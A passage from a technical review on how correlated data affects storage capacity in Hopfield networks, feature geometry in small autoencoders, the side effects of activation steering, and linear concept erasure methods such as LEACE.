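The rule also has practical drawbacks, which *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (2024) describes. Inverting the matrix requires information about the whole network, whereas a Hebbian weight depends only on the two neurons it connects. Storing one more pattern requires repeating the whole calculation.

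Some rules that need less computation also reduce the harm from correlation. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) compared how much capacity different rules lost as the patterns became more correlated. A rule that Minai designed for correlated data in 1997, based on the covariance of the sending neurons, was consistently among the least sensitive to correlation. A family of Bayesian rules did equally well at storing individual patterns but clearly worse at extracting prototypes.

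A correction can also help dense associative memories. In *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, Sakurai, Shimokawa and colleagues (2026) calculated that the number of patterns a fourth-order memory can store grows as N³/ln N if the patterns are unbiased, but no faster than N² if they share a fixed bias. Within their approximation, adding a term that cancels the average crosstalk restored the N³/ln N growth.

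### Noise and nearly identical patterns

Separating similar patterns makes the readings more sensitive to noise. Suppose the state contains independent noise with variance s² at each neuron. A raw reading then has noise variance s²/N, but for two patterns with overlap ρ, a decorrelated reading has variance

s²/(N(1 − ρ²)).

The standard deviation is 1.15 times that of the raw reading at an overlap of 0.5, 2.3 times at 0.9 and 7.1 times at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the overlap approaches 1. At 0.99 the patterns differ at only one neuron in 200, so very little of the state distinguishes them.

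Noise that makes the first pattern's reading too high usually makes the second's too low, and vice versa. Because the patterns are nearly the same, most of the error cancels when the network adds the patterns up again. The projected state is less noisy than the original, since the projection deletes all noise outside the space of the patterns. The amplification matters mainly to someone who wants to know how much of each pattern is present, as biologists sometimes do. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe using decorrelated readings to compare a cell's gene activity with the profiles of known cell types, which are often highly correlated within an organ.

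Correcting many small overlaps can add much less noise than correcting one large one. The 50 biased patterns on which the Hebbian rule failed had an average overlap of only 0.09. If every overlap were 0.09, the projection rule would remove all the crosstalk and increase the noise variance of each reading by only 8%.

Inverting the matrix can also fail numerically. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) extended the projection rule to dense memories that recall sequences. With polynomial interactions, the extended rule handled large correlations better than the uncorrected memory did, but with exponential interactions, small values in the pseudo-inverse made the simulations unstable.

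### The best possible weights

Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns a network could store if its weights could be chosen freely. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, explain how the question reduces to a single neuron. A set of patterns is stored if, in every pattern, each neuron's input has the right sign. The weights into one neuron don't constrain the weights into another, so each neuron can be treated as a separate perceptron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and outputs the sign. Each pattern rules out the weight vectors that would give that neuron the wrong sign. Gardner calculated the volume of weight vectors that remain, and the capacity is the number of patterns at which this volume shrinks to zero. For independent random patterns, the capacity is 2 patterns per neuron.

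For patterns with mean activity m, whose average overlap is m², Gardner (1987) found that the optimal capacity increases with m². Solving her equations for weights that only just store the patterns gives these values:

| Share of neurons that are +1 | Average overlap | Patterns per neuron | Bits per neuron in each pattern | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
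| 75% | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.81 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 3.9 | 0.47 | 1.83 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.29 | 1.74 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 19 | 0.08 | 1.55 |

The number of patterns the network can store grows without limit as the patterns become more alike, because the weights can push each neuron towards its usual value and only the exceptions need careful tuning. But each pattern contains less information. If 95% of the values are +1, a pattern carries 0.29 bits per neuron, compared with 1 bit for an unbiased pattern. The total information stored falls from 2 bits per weight towards about 0.72.

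With m = 0.3, Gardner's limit is about 2.1 patterns per neuron, so suitable weights could store about 2,100 patterns in the network of 1,000 neurons where the Hebbian rule failed with 50. At that limit, though, the patterns are only guaranteed to be stable, and some neurons have almost no margin for error.

### Similar inputs that need different outputs

Correlation can lower even the optimal capacity when similar inputs must produce different outputs. In 1995, López, Schröder and Opper, in *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, studied a perceptron whose inputs come in correlated pairs. Let R be the overlap between the two inputs in a pair, with its sign reversed if they require opposite outputs. Inputs in different pairs are uncorrelated. The capacity α, in patterns per input dimension, is then given by

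1/α = 1/4 + arccos(R)/2π.

For R = 0 this gives the usual capacity of 2. If two inputs overlap by 0.5, the capacity is 2.4 when they need the same output but only 1.71 when they need opposite outputs. The capacity rises to 4 for identical inputs with the same output and approaches 4/3 for nearly identical inputs with opposite outputs. If the inputs are exactly identical, no weights can produce opposite outputs. When the outputs are random, the harder and easier pairs balance and the capacity is again 2, however correlated the inputs are. Simulations with 100 inputs agreed with the formula.

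López and colleagues also considered larger groups of similar inputs, for which the capacity can fall closer to 1. By a theorem of Thomas Cover, it can't fall below 1 as long as every set of N or fewer inputs is linearly independent.

This is consistent with Gardner's result. In a Hopfield network the patterns supply both the inputs and the required outputs, so two patterns with an overlap of 0.5 require the same output at 75% of neurons and opposite outputs at 25%. López and colleagues showed that when pairs have different values of R, the reciprocals of their capacities should be averaged. Here that gives a capacity of 1/(0.75/2.4 + 0.25/1.71), or about 2.18. Correlation helps this memory slightly because similar patterns require the same output more often than opposite outputs. A classifier that has to separate two kinds of similar input doesn't get this benefit.

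### Correlation between neighbouring neurons

Correlation within each pattern, called spatial correlation, can also raise capacity when the weights are optimal, although it lowers Löwe's capacity bounds for the Hebbian rule. In *Storage of spatially correlated patterns in autoassociative memories*, Monasson (1993) calculated that weak spatial correlation raises the capacity for optimal weights above 2 patterns per neuron. Simulations with up to 200 neurons showed an increase for stronger correlation as well. As with biased patterns, the total information stored seems to fall.

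The extra capacity comes from positive weights between neighbours. The correlated patterns consist of blocks of equal values, so in the middle of a block, the neighbours on both sides push a neuron towards its correct value. At the edge of a block the two pushes roughly cancel, so the remaining weights have to be tuned mostly for the edges. Monasson warned that this advantage depends on neurons that take only the values +1 and −1. For these neurons only the sign of the input matters, so an extra push does no harm, but it would change the response of a neuron with continuous values.

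Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, found a similar increase with a different training method. During training, each neuron receives input from the other neurons and a target input that carries its correct value. The method adjusts the weights to maximise redundancy, which is the information about the neuron's output that both inputs provide. After training, the neuron no longer needs the target input, because the input from the other neurons determines the correct value.

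On independent random patterns, a network of 100 neurons trained this way stored 1.59 patterns per neuron. Blümel and colleagues then generated patterns with blocks of equal values. As the correlation increased, the capacity of the redundancy-trained network rose, while that of a Hebbian network fell. Since both networks were tested on the same kind of correlation, the learning rule must account for the opposite trends. These first experiments did not include correlation between different patterns. Above about 0.8 patterns per neuron, all the learning methods they compared were almost unable to correct errors in the cue.

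### From stored patterns to features

In some respects, a stored pattern resembles a feature direction in a larger network. The memory's neurons correspond to the dimensions of activation space, and its state corresponds to the activation vector h. The overlap between two patterns corresponds to the cosine between two feature directions, and crosstalk corresponds to interference.

The arithmetic of reading is exactly the same. In the earlier example with w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.6, 0.8), reading B along w_B is like a raw reading, and the probe (0, 1.25) gives the decorrelated one. The probe amplifies noise by a factor equal to its length, 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25. A network that reads overlapping features without interference therefore gets noisier readings. Some steering methods make a similar correction with the inverse of a covariance matrix.

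In superposition, however, the feature directions can't all be linearly independent, so the overlap matrix has no inverse and no set of linear probes can read every feature without interference. With the five directions of the pentagon, for example, the projection rule would return every point in the plane unchanged. Gardner's memory can hold more patterns than it has neurons because only the signs have to be right. It also recalls one pattern at a time, whereas a language model may have many features active at once, and their strengths can matter. Gardner's calculation doesn't include the sparse activity that keeps interference tolerable in superposition.

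Correlation also means something different for stored patterns than for feature directions. The patterns in a memory are the data, so similar patterns overlap. Feature directions are learned, and capacity calculations can't predict which angles training will produce because they start from the patterns and their overlaps. Bielmeier and Friedland suggest that large language models could face limits on correlated inputs similar to those they measured in dense memories, but leave this as a hypothesis for future work.

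Even within a memory, capacity is a poor guide to the effects of steering. If a pattern is stored, the total input to every neuron has the right sign when the network is in that pattern. This limits the combined interference, but individual contributions may still be large if they cancel or push the input toward the right sign. Steering also moves the network away from the stored patterns, and the signs are guaranteed only at those patterns.

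The two patterns with an overlap of 0.5 make this concrete. Both the Hebbian rule and the projection rule store them perfectly. Suppose the network is in the second pattern and somebody ablates the first by projection, which leaves

ξ² − 0.5ξ¹.

The raw reading of the second pattern falls from 1 to 0.75, so the ablation appears to have damaged it. The decorrelated reading of the second pattern stays at 1, but that of the first falls from 0 to −0.5, which means the pattern that was supposed to disappear is now present with a negative sign. Which side effect matters depends on how the rest of the system reads the state. The capacity is the same either way.

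Amplification is ambiguous in a similar way. Adding α times the second pattern to a network that is in the first raises the raw reading of the first by 0.5α but doesn't change its decorrelated reading. If the network then applies its weights and takes signs, both rules return exactly the first pattern when α is below 1 and exactly the second when α is above 1.

Monasson's analysis includes a case where a network with higher capacity is also disturbed more by a small change. In a large network storing uncorrelated patterns, flipping one neuron hardly affects the others, and the network restores the original pattern. When the network stores enough spatially correlated patterns, flipping one neuron inside a block can cause its neighbours to flip, and the change spreads to the edge of the block. The positive weights that raise the capacity also spread the error. The damage is small relative to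 a large network but many times larger than the original change. Higher capacity for correlated patterns is therefore not evidence that changing one item will leave related items unchanged.

### Links between memories

The comparison between memories and superposition has also led to a hypothesis about why superposition arises. Burns (2024), in *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model*, built a memory in which a graph can link two patterns even if they don't resemble each other. The update pulls the network towards the current pattern with strength a and towards the patterns linked to it with strength h. When both strengths are positive, the network can't recall a linked pattern without also recalling some of its neighbours.

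This resembles one feature causing another more than two directions overlapping. Burns chooses the links separately from the patterns, so activating one item can activate another no matter how little their patterns overlap. Inverting the overlap matrix would not remove this effect, because the links are part of what the network is meant to recall.

Burns hypothesizes that transformers will exhibit superposition if they efficiently learn linked structures of this kind. The idea draws on neuroscience, where related memories often share some neurons, and the extent of sharing may reflect how closely the memories are related. Burns also proposes ways to look for such structures in a transformer's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Superposition doesn't require links, because Elhage and colleagues had already produced it with independent features, but links might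 still influence which features share neurons.

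## Small autoencoders trained on correlated features

Researchers have trained small autoencoders on features whose correlations they could control or measure, to find out which overlaps a network learns from correlated data. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it.

### The first experiments with correlated features

Elhage and colleagues used an autoencoder that compresses n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n. If feature i has strength x_i and direction w_i, the compressed state is h = Σ_i x_i w_i. The network reads each feature back along the direction that stored it:

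x̂_i = ReLU(w_i·h + b_i).

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The network also learns the bias b_i, and a negative bias removes small positive values as well. Training minimises the squared difference between x_i and x̂_i.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the smallest case, in which two independent features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. When only one is present, its reading is 1 and the other's is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The reconstruction fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the network recovers about 95% of the variance of each. A linear decoder, which has no ReLU, can't recover more than 50%.

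This failure happens more often when the two features tend to occur together. The reconstruction is always right if they never do, but if they always occur together with equal strength, both are lost because the state is always zero. Representing two features in opposite directions therefore works well when they are anti-correlated.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found experimental support for this reasoning. They simulated correlation by switching all the features in a set on and off together, while drawing their strengths independently, and anti-correlation by allowing only one feature in a set to be present at a time. The networks represented anti-correlated features in opposite directions. They made correlated features orthogonal where there was room, because a ReLU can't remove interference between two features that are both present. In a network with two correlated sets of ten features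 in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, and most of the interference was between the sets.

Two dimensions don't have enough room to do this for three correlated pairs. When the features were rare, the network arranged them as a hexagon, with the two members of each pair next to each other. When they were more common, the two members of a pair merged. The network stored their sum, (a + b)/√2, and dropped their difference, so the state no longer distinguished them. No pairs merged when features were present up to about 5% of the time, and all three merged at 25–50%.

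### Interference that improves the reconstruction

In most of these experiments interference was a cost that the network had to avoid or filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that it can also improve the reconstruction. They split each reading into signal and interference, like the signal and crosstalk in a Hopfield network:

x̂_i = ReLU(|w_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j + b_i).

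Interference from features independent of x_i acts as noise, but features correlated with x_i carry information about it that the network can use.

The proof sketch concerns an autoencoder without the ReLU, with each feature measured as a deviation from its average. The best such network projects the data onto its top m principal components, the m orthogonal directions that capture the most variance. Let e_i = x_i − x̂_i be the reconstruction error. Rearranging the split gives

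interference = (1 − |w_i|²) x_i − e_i.

If the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less, the data vary in at most m independent directions and the projection loses nothing. Then e_i = 0, and the interference equals (1 − |w_i|²)x_i, which is the part of x_i that the signal leaves out. Because |w_i|² is at most 1 in a projection, the interference either is zero or has the same sign as the signal.

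For example, two words that always appear together can share one dimension, with w_A = w_B = 1/√2. When both are present, each gets a reading of 0.5 from itself plus 0.5 from the other, for a total of 1. This is the same geometry as the merged pairs of 2022, but here it loses no information because the two words' values never differ. If A appeared alone, both words would get a reading of 0.5.

The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so some error remains. This error can produce negative readings or falsely indicate that a word is present. The ReLU and a negative bias remove much of it, so a network can use helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

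Prieto and colleagues also explain why weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, favours the projection. A network that relies on filtering needs |w_i|² close to 1 for every feature it represents, so its total squared weight is about n. In the projection, the total is exactly m, however many features share the m dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 for filtering and 1,000 for the projection. The projection's advantage is largest when m is much smaller than n. This comparison is between two idealised solutions, and the paper doesn't give a complete rule for when training favours each one.

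Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 features arranged like the months, so that neighbours often occurred together. They kept these correlations fixed and trained autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions, m. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder reproduced the circular structure of the data's principal components, as a linear one did. With six to ten dimensions, it stored the features in opposite pairs. With 12, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

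### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and represented each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs as a list with a one for each word that appeared in it and a zero for each word that didn't. They trained ReLU autoencoders on about 1.6 million of these lists. Each word is a feature, so the researchers knew every feature and could measure every correlation, which isn't possible in a language model.

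With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but became stronger again when the researchers added weight decay, as the weight argument predicts. Even words that the network reconstructed badly were in sensible clusters, so the direction of such a word may mainly represent the subject it belongs to.

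In the text, January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the first two principal components of the month data form a circle. The first two principal components of the 12 month directions in a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions also formed a circle. No two of these directions were orthogonal, but a linear decoder could still recover the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, in which features overlap but a linear decoder can still recover them. In non-linear superposition, as in the example of two opposite features, only a non-linear decoder can recover them.

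The network's representations of seasonal words aligned with those of the months they occur with. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was just 0.2 instead of 1. Interference from words such as "December" and "day" raised the reading, and in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", interference brought it closer to 1. A list of all 12 months had little effect on the reading because their contributions almost cancelled. The negative bias and the ReLU kept the reading low when the usual context appeared without "Christmas". The drawback is a weaker reading when the word appears in an unusual context.

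"Beatles" depended on context even more. The network could hardly reconstruct the word when it appeared alone, but in real samples the R² values for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames were above 0.5. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples containing "Beatles" and in every sample containing "mbar", a unit of air pressure.

Prieto and colleagues then counted the words in each kind of superposition in a network with 800 dimensions, using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 presumably fell below the threshold with both decoders. These counts don't show how many words benefit from interference. A frequent word whose direction barely overlaps with any other still counts as in linear superposition, because any nonzero overlap satisfies the definition.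 A word can also need both its context and the ReLU, as "Beatles" seems to.

The main results also held on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the networks produced similar clusters and a circle for the days of the week. A two-layer transformer trained to list the words that had appeared so far also produced clusters and a circle of months.

### Why the results differ

Both papers found that correlated features become orthogonal when there are enough dimensions and share directions when there are not. The papers differ in how well sharing works, which depends on the data. In the 2022 experiment with three pairs, the covariance has three equally large components, and two dimensions can't hold them all. The strengths of the two features in a pair were also independent, which for rare features gives a correlation of only about 0.75, so merging a pair discards information. In text,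 many words vary with a smaller number of subjects, and the network only has to reconstruct whether each word is present. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

Word embedding models illustrate the effect of the objective. These models learn a vector for each word from co-occurrence alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the result that, with enough dimensions, the inner product of two word vectors is approximately

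2(P_ij − P_i P_j)/(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear near each other and P_i P_j is what it would be by chance. The overlap is zero for words that meet at the chance rate and 1 for words that meet three times as often. Adding dimensions to an autoencoder makes the overlaps between correlated words disappear, because its task is to tell the words apart. Adding them to an embedding model makes the overlaps match the correlations more closely, because its task is to reproduce the co-occurrence statistics.

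Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from these statistics and found a close match in both word embeddings and large language models. At moderate embedding sizes, the circle remained even when they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. Many other words vary with the season, and these were enough to put the months in order. Two features can therefore have overlapping directions even if they never occur together, and a prediction based only on how often they co-occur would miss this overlap.

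Raw counts can also mislead when a word has two meanings. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) counted month names in Wikipedia text and found "may" about six times as often as other months, because most occurrences were the verb. Keeping only the 16% that looked like the month raised the average cosine between the predicted and actual month vectors from 0.90 to 0.96.

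### Do separate networks learn the same geometry?

If the data determine the overlaps, we could expect steering to have similar side effects in different networks trained on the same data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how far correlation determines the geometry. They used classifiers rather than autoencoders. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes.

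The researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points under each of three conditions. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, each input was coupled to one from another class, so the two were present together. In the third, the classes were arranged in a cycle, and neighbours tended to be present together. For each pair of networks, the researchers compared the cosines between all the class directions. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of cosines are perfectly correlated.

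| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Paired | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

When the inputs were independent, each network could learn almost any arrangement of the classes. Pairing made the two paired classes orthogonal, as in the 2022 autoencoders, but didn't constrain the rest of the arrangement, which is why it helped less as the number of classes grew. Cyclic correlation linked every class to the others, so the arrangement could vary little.

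Image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch on the same pictures also arranged the classes in similar ways. But when the researchers started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, its accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the shared arrangement reflects which classes the networks confuse, so it disappears when there is little confusion.

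### What the geometry predicts for steering

Adding αw_A to the state of one of these autoencoders raises the reading of B by the familiar α(w_A·w_B), before the bias and the ReLU. The directions here differ in length, so the reading of A rises by α|w_A|². The side effect on B, as a share of the intended effect, is therefore

(w_A·w_B)/|w_A|².

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for sparse autoencoder features in language models. If "December" and "Christmas" have a positive overlap, amplifying "December" should raise "Christmas".

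Ablating A changes the reading of B by

−(w_A·h)(w_A·w_B)/|w_A|².

Deleting the "December" direction should weaken "Christmas" in a text that activates that direction. The text doesn't have to contain the word "December", because "Christmas" itself activates part of the direction.

These papers did not run this test. None of them amplified or deleted a single feature's direction and measured what happened to its correlates.

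The geometry also gives more specific predictions, which depend on the size of the network. For 12 equally common months with perfectly cyclic correlations, the best projection into two dimensions places the month directions evenly around a circle. In the Wikipedia counts of *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, the next two principal components form another circle, which the months go round twice a year. A projection into four dimensions would include both. If somebody amplifies January until its own reading has risen by 1, the other months should change by these amounts:

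| Distance from January | Two dimensions | Four dimensions | Twelve dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (December, February) | +0.87 | +0.68 | 0 |
| 2 months (November, March) | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months (October, April) | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 months (September, May) | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 months (August, June) | −0.87 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 6 months (July) | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In two dimensions, the side effects follow the correlations closely. In four dimensions, the nearest months still rise, but March doesn't change even though it is positively correlated with January, and July doesn't change even though it is the month least likely to appear with January. In 12 dimensions, there are no side effects. Even in a linear network with perfectly regular data, predicting the side effects therefore requires knowing both the correlations and how many components the network has kept.

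Deletion follows a different pattern. In the two-dimensional case, deleting January from a text that mentions only February lowers the reading of February by 75%. If the text mentions only July, deleting January removes July completely, because their directions are exactly opposite.

The ReLU adds a threshold. If B is absent and its value before the ReLU is −0.3, a side effect of +0.2 leaves the output at zero, while +0.5 raises it to 0.2. Weak steering might therefore seem to have no side effects on absent words, and stronger steering would reveal them. In a text whose context already supports B, weaker steering would be enough to produce a visible effect.

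Side effects should also be larger when the target is a poorly represented word. Suppose w_A has length 0.3, w_B has length 0.9 and their cosine is 0.6, so their inner product is 0.162. Amplifying A raises B 1.8 times as much as it raises A, while amplifying B raises A only 0.2 times as much as it raises B. Steering towards a word like "Beatles", which the network mostly reconstructs from context, might mainly strengthen that context.

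The closest evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers by Stevinson and colleagues. They made small changes to a picture's pixels so that the network misclassified it, then measured how the scores of all the other classes changed. Changes that made the network classify a truck as a car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection shared two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions were large and predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. However, the researchers changed the input rather than the activations, and they searched for changes that would fool the network.

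The older and newer results imply that steering will disturb different features. If correlated features are orthogonal and interfere mainly with unrelated ones, amplifying "fur" should not affect "ears" but might disturb "windows". If the network uses constructive interference, amplifying "fur" should also increase "ears". *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that side effects in language models are closer to this second case, and that researchers have too often attributed them to random superposition. On this view, making the directions orthogonal might remove useful information along with the side effects. The autoencoder would certainly recover "Beatles" less accurately, because it relies on that word's overlap with others.

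All these predictions rely on the autoencoder reading each feature along the same direction that stores it. A language model's later layers don't have to do this. Prieto and colleagues leave autoencoders with separate reading directions to future work.

### Features that encode a value

Geometry can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a number such as a latitude. The words in the Wikipedia experiments are presence-coding features, whose directions overlap only if the data are correlated and space is limited. Value-coding features can form a circle or a map just because the network's task requires the numbers.

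To demonstrate this, they trained a network on pairs of cities from the 1,000 largest in the US to identify which of eight compass directions leads from one to the other. No pair appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations between cities that could have produced a map, but the network learned one anyway. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98. A second network, trained to add whole numbers modulo 113 (starting again from 0 after 112), arranged the numbers in circles, using their sines and cosines.

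Prieto and colleagues then checked whether the networks used these values. They kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the remaining dimensions, more than 90% of the total, with their averages. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on the map task and from 100% to 94% on addition. When they removed only the value-coding directions, accuracy fell to 22% on the map task and 3% on addition.

Steering with a latitude direction can move a city's represented location north, which should change its relation to every other city. A table of co-occurrences would not predict those changes. Steering too far can also produce an impossible value, such as a cosine greater than 1.

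Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether a geometric structure matches the co-occurrence of its features. In language models, this check may not show why the structure exists. Karkada and colleagues found that simple word embeddings, which learn only from co-occurrence, also contain the coordinates of places, so a map can arise from co-occurrence alone. The circle of months matches co-occurrence, but it could also help a model work out which month comes five months after November. If the circle both reflects co-occurrence and helps with such calculations, amplifying "January" might make related words more likely and also change the answers to questions about dates.

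## Removing one concept from a representation and testing related concepts

Deleting one feature from a network may also remove part of a related feature. If the two are related only because their directions overlap, simple geometry gives the size of the loss. Experiments on trained networks are harder to interpret because related concepts tend to be correlated, similar in meaning and stored in overlapping directions all at once.

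### How much of A goes with B

Let w_A and w_B have length one and a cosine of ρ. Ablating B by projection turns w_A into w_A − ρw_B, which has a squared length of

1 − ρ².

At ρ = 0.6, A keeps 64% of its squared length, or 80% of its length. At ρ = 0.95, it keeps just under 10% of its squared length and 31% of its length. The sign of ρ makes no difference, so ablating B shortens A equally whether A points toward B or away from it. Small overlaps do little harm, since A loses only 1% of its squared length at a cosine of 0.1.

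A slanted projection (the usual term is "oblique") can delete B and leave A exactly as it was. To see what this costs, split w_A into ρw_B and a remainder perpendicular to w_B, which has length √(1 − ρ²). The map sends w_B to zero, so it has to rebuild all of w_A from the remainder, and this means stretching the remainder by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ²).

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that there is a minimum amplification for any linear map that removes B and preserves A. The minimum factor is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and 3.2 at ρ = 0.95. If ρ is 1 or −1, removing B leaves nothing of A, so no linear map can separate the two features.

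As noted earlier, a probe that reads overlapping features without interference amplifies noise by the same factor. With the earlier directions w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.6, 0.8), the slanted map turns (0.8, −0.6) into (1.25, 0). It amplifies noise and any other feature along that direction by 25%, so sparing A can create a side effect elsewhere. Samanta and colleagues derive an inequality showing that a map that removes B without amplifying anything must change A by at least 20% of A's length at ρ = 0.6 and 69% at ρ = 0.95.

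### What LEACE guarantees

These calculations assume that the direction of B is known. Researchers usually estimate it from labelled examples, so correlations in the data can affect the estimate. A standard method for erasing a concept is least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. It guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess. They proved that this is equivalent to two simpler conditions: the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept, and no dimension of the activations covaries with the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, any projection that deletes the difference-of-means direction is therefore enough.

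Many projections can remove a concept's direction from the activations. LEACE uses the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It whitens the activations, which gives them equal variance in every direction, removes the concept's direction with an ordinary projection, and then reverses the whitening. The result is usually a slanted projection. An ordinary projection moves each point to the nearest point in a given subspace, but removing the concept only fixes the direction that must disappear. The subspace where the edited points end up is still free to vary, and a different subspace can make the average move smaller.

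The guarantee doesn't protect other features. Take the earlier example of two orthogonal features where A occurs in 80% of the texts with B and 20% of those without, so the difference-of-means vector for B is w_B + 0.6w_A. If each feature occurs in half of all texts and nothing else in the activations is related to A or B, LEACE reduces to

h' = h − (x_B − 0.5)(w_B + 0.6w_A),

where x_B is 1 if B is present and 0 otherwise. Afterwards the reading of B is 0.5 in every text. The reading of A falls by 0.3 in texts with B and rises by 0.3 in texts without it.

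So LEACE changes A even though the two directions don't overlap. Some change to A is unavoidable, because anyone who could still read A exactly could use it to guess B with 80% accuracy. Ablating only w_B would leave A unchanged in this example, but B could still be guessed from A. "Removing B" can mean deleting its direction or making B unpredictable from the representation, and only the second requires damaging correlated features.

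*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces a variant called SPLICE, which gives the same guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as A. In the example, the reading of A becomes 1.56x_A − 0.94x_B plus a constant. This new reading no longer covaries with B and covaries with A as much as before, but it differs from the original reading.

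Holstege and colleagues also proved that a new linear classifier, trained without regularisation on the edited activations, makes the same predictions after any projection that deletes the same direction. The slant of the projection matters when the component that uses the activations stays fixed, as the later layers of a language model do. A newly trained probe can therefore recover A even if the network itself no longer decodes it correctly.

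### Two features on one axis

Samanta and colleagues tested these edits in small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others. They gave A and B exactly opposite directions, an arrangement that training can also produce, and kept all feature directions fixed while the network learned to decode them. They tried several ways of removing B in 30 such networks.

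The measure of how well a network still detected B is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher B output than a random input without it, where 0.5 is chance. The errors are mean squared errors.

| Intervention | Detection of B | Error on A | Average error on the 15 features other than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
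| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output to stay near zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Removing B's direction or applying LEACE roughly doubled the error on A. After either edit, the network's output for A was no more accurate than always outputting zero, which would give an error of about 0.041. The formula predicts this for ρ = −1. A forecast based on correlation would have predicted no damage, because the features were independent.

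Feature A's error rose about eight times as much as the average remaining feature's, but the 14 remaining features together account for more than 60% of the added error. In four dimensions, deleting one direction removes a quarter of a random direction's squared length on average, so many moderate overlaps can cause more total harm than one perfect overlap.

The last two interventions left A intact only because they changed nothing that A depends on. Each output has its own weights, so adjusting B's output can't affect A's when the feature directions are fixed. Dividing B's output by 17 also doesn't remove B, because it leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged.

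### A silent output does not show deletion

Training B's output to stay near zero reduced detection of B to chance without harming A, but the network did this mostly by lowering B's bias until the ReLU turned the output into zero. When Samanta and colleagues restored the old bias and changed nothing else, detection of B rose from 0.504 to 0.820. In networks with a smoother output function called GELU, the same training shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but detection stayed at 0.851.

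A larger output doesn't prove recovery either. In a separate set of 100 networks, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value made B's output larger again, but detection fell to 0.159, far below chance. The output was highest when A was present and B was absent. A test of whether a feature remains therefore needs to include inputs that lack it, especially inputs that contain closely related features.

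Training on other features can also weaken B. In the 30 networks with a silenced B output, the researchers let the feature directions change and trained only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, the length stayed at exactly 0.2. B was independent of the other features, so it could only interfere with their readings, and training reduced this interference by shortening B's direction.

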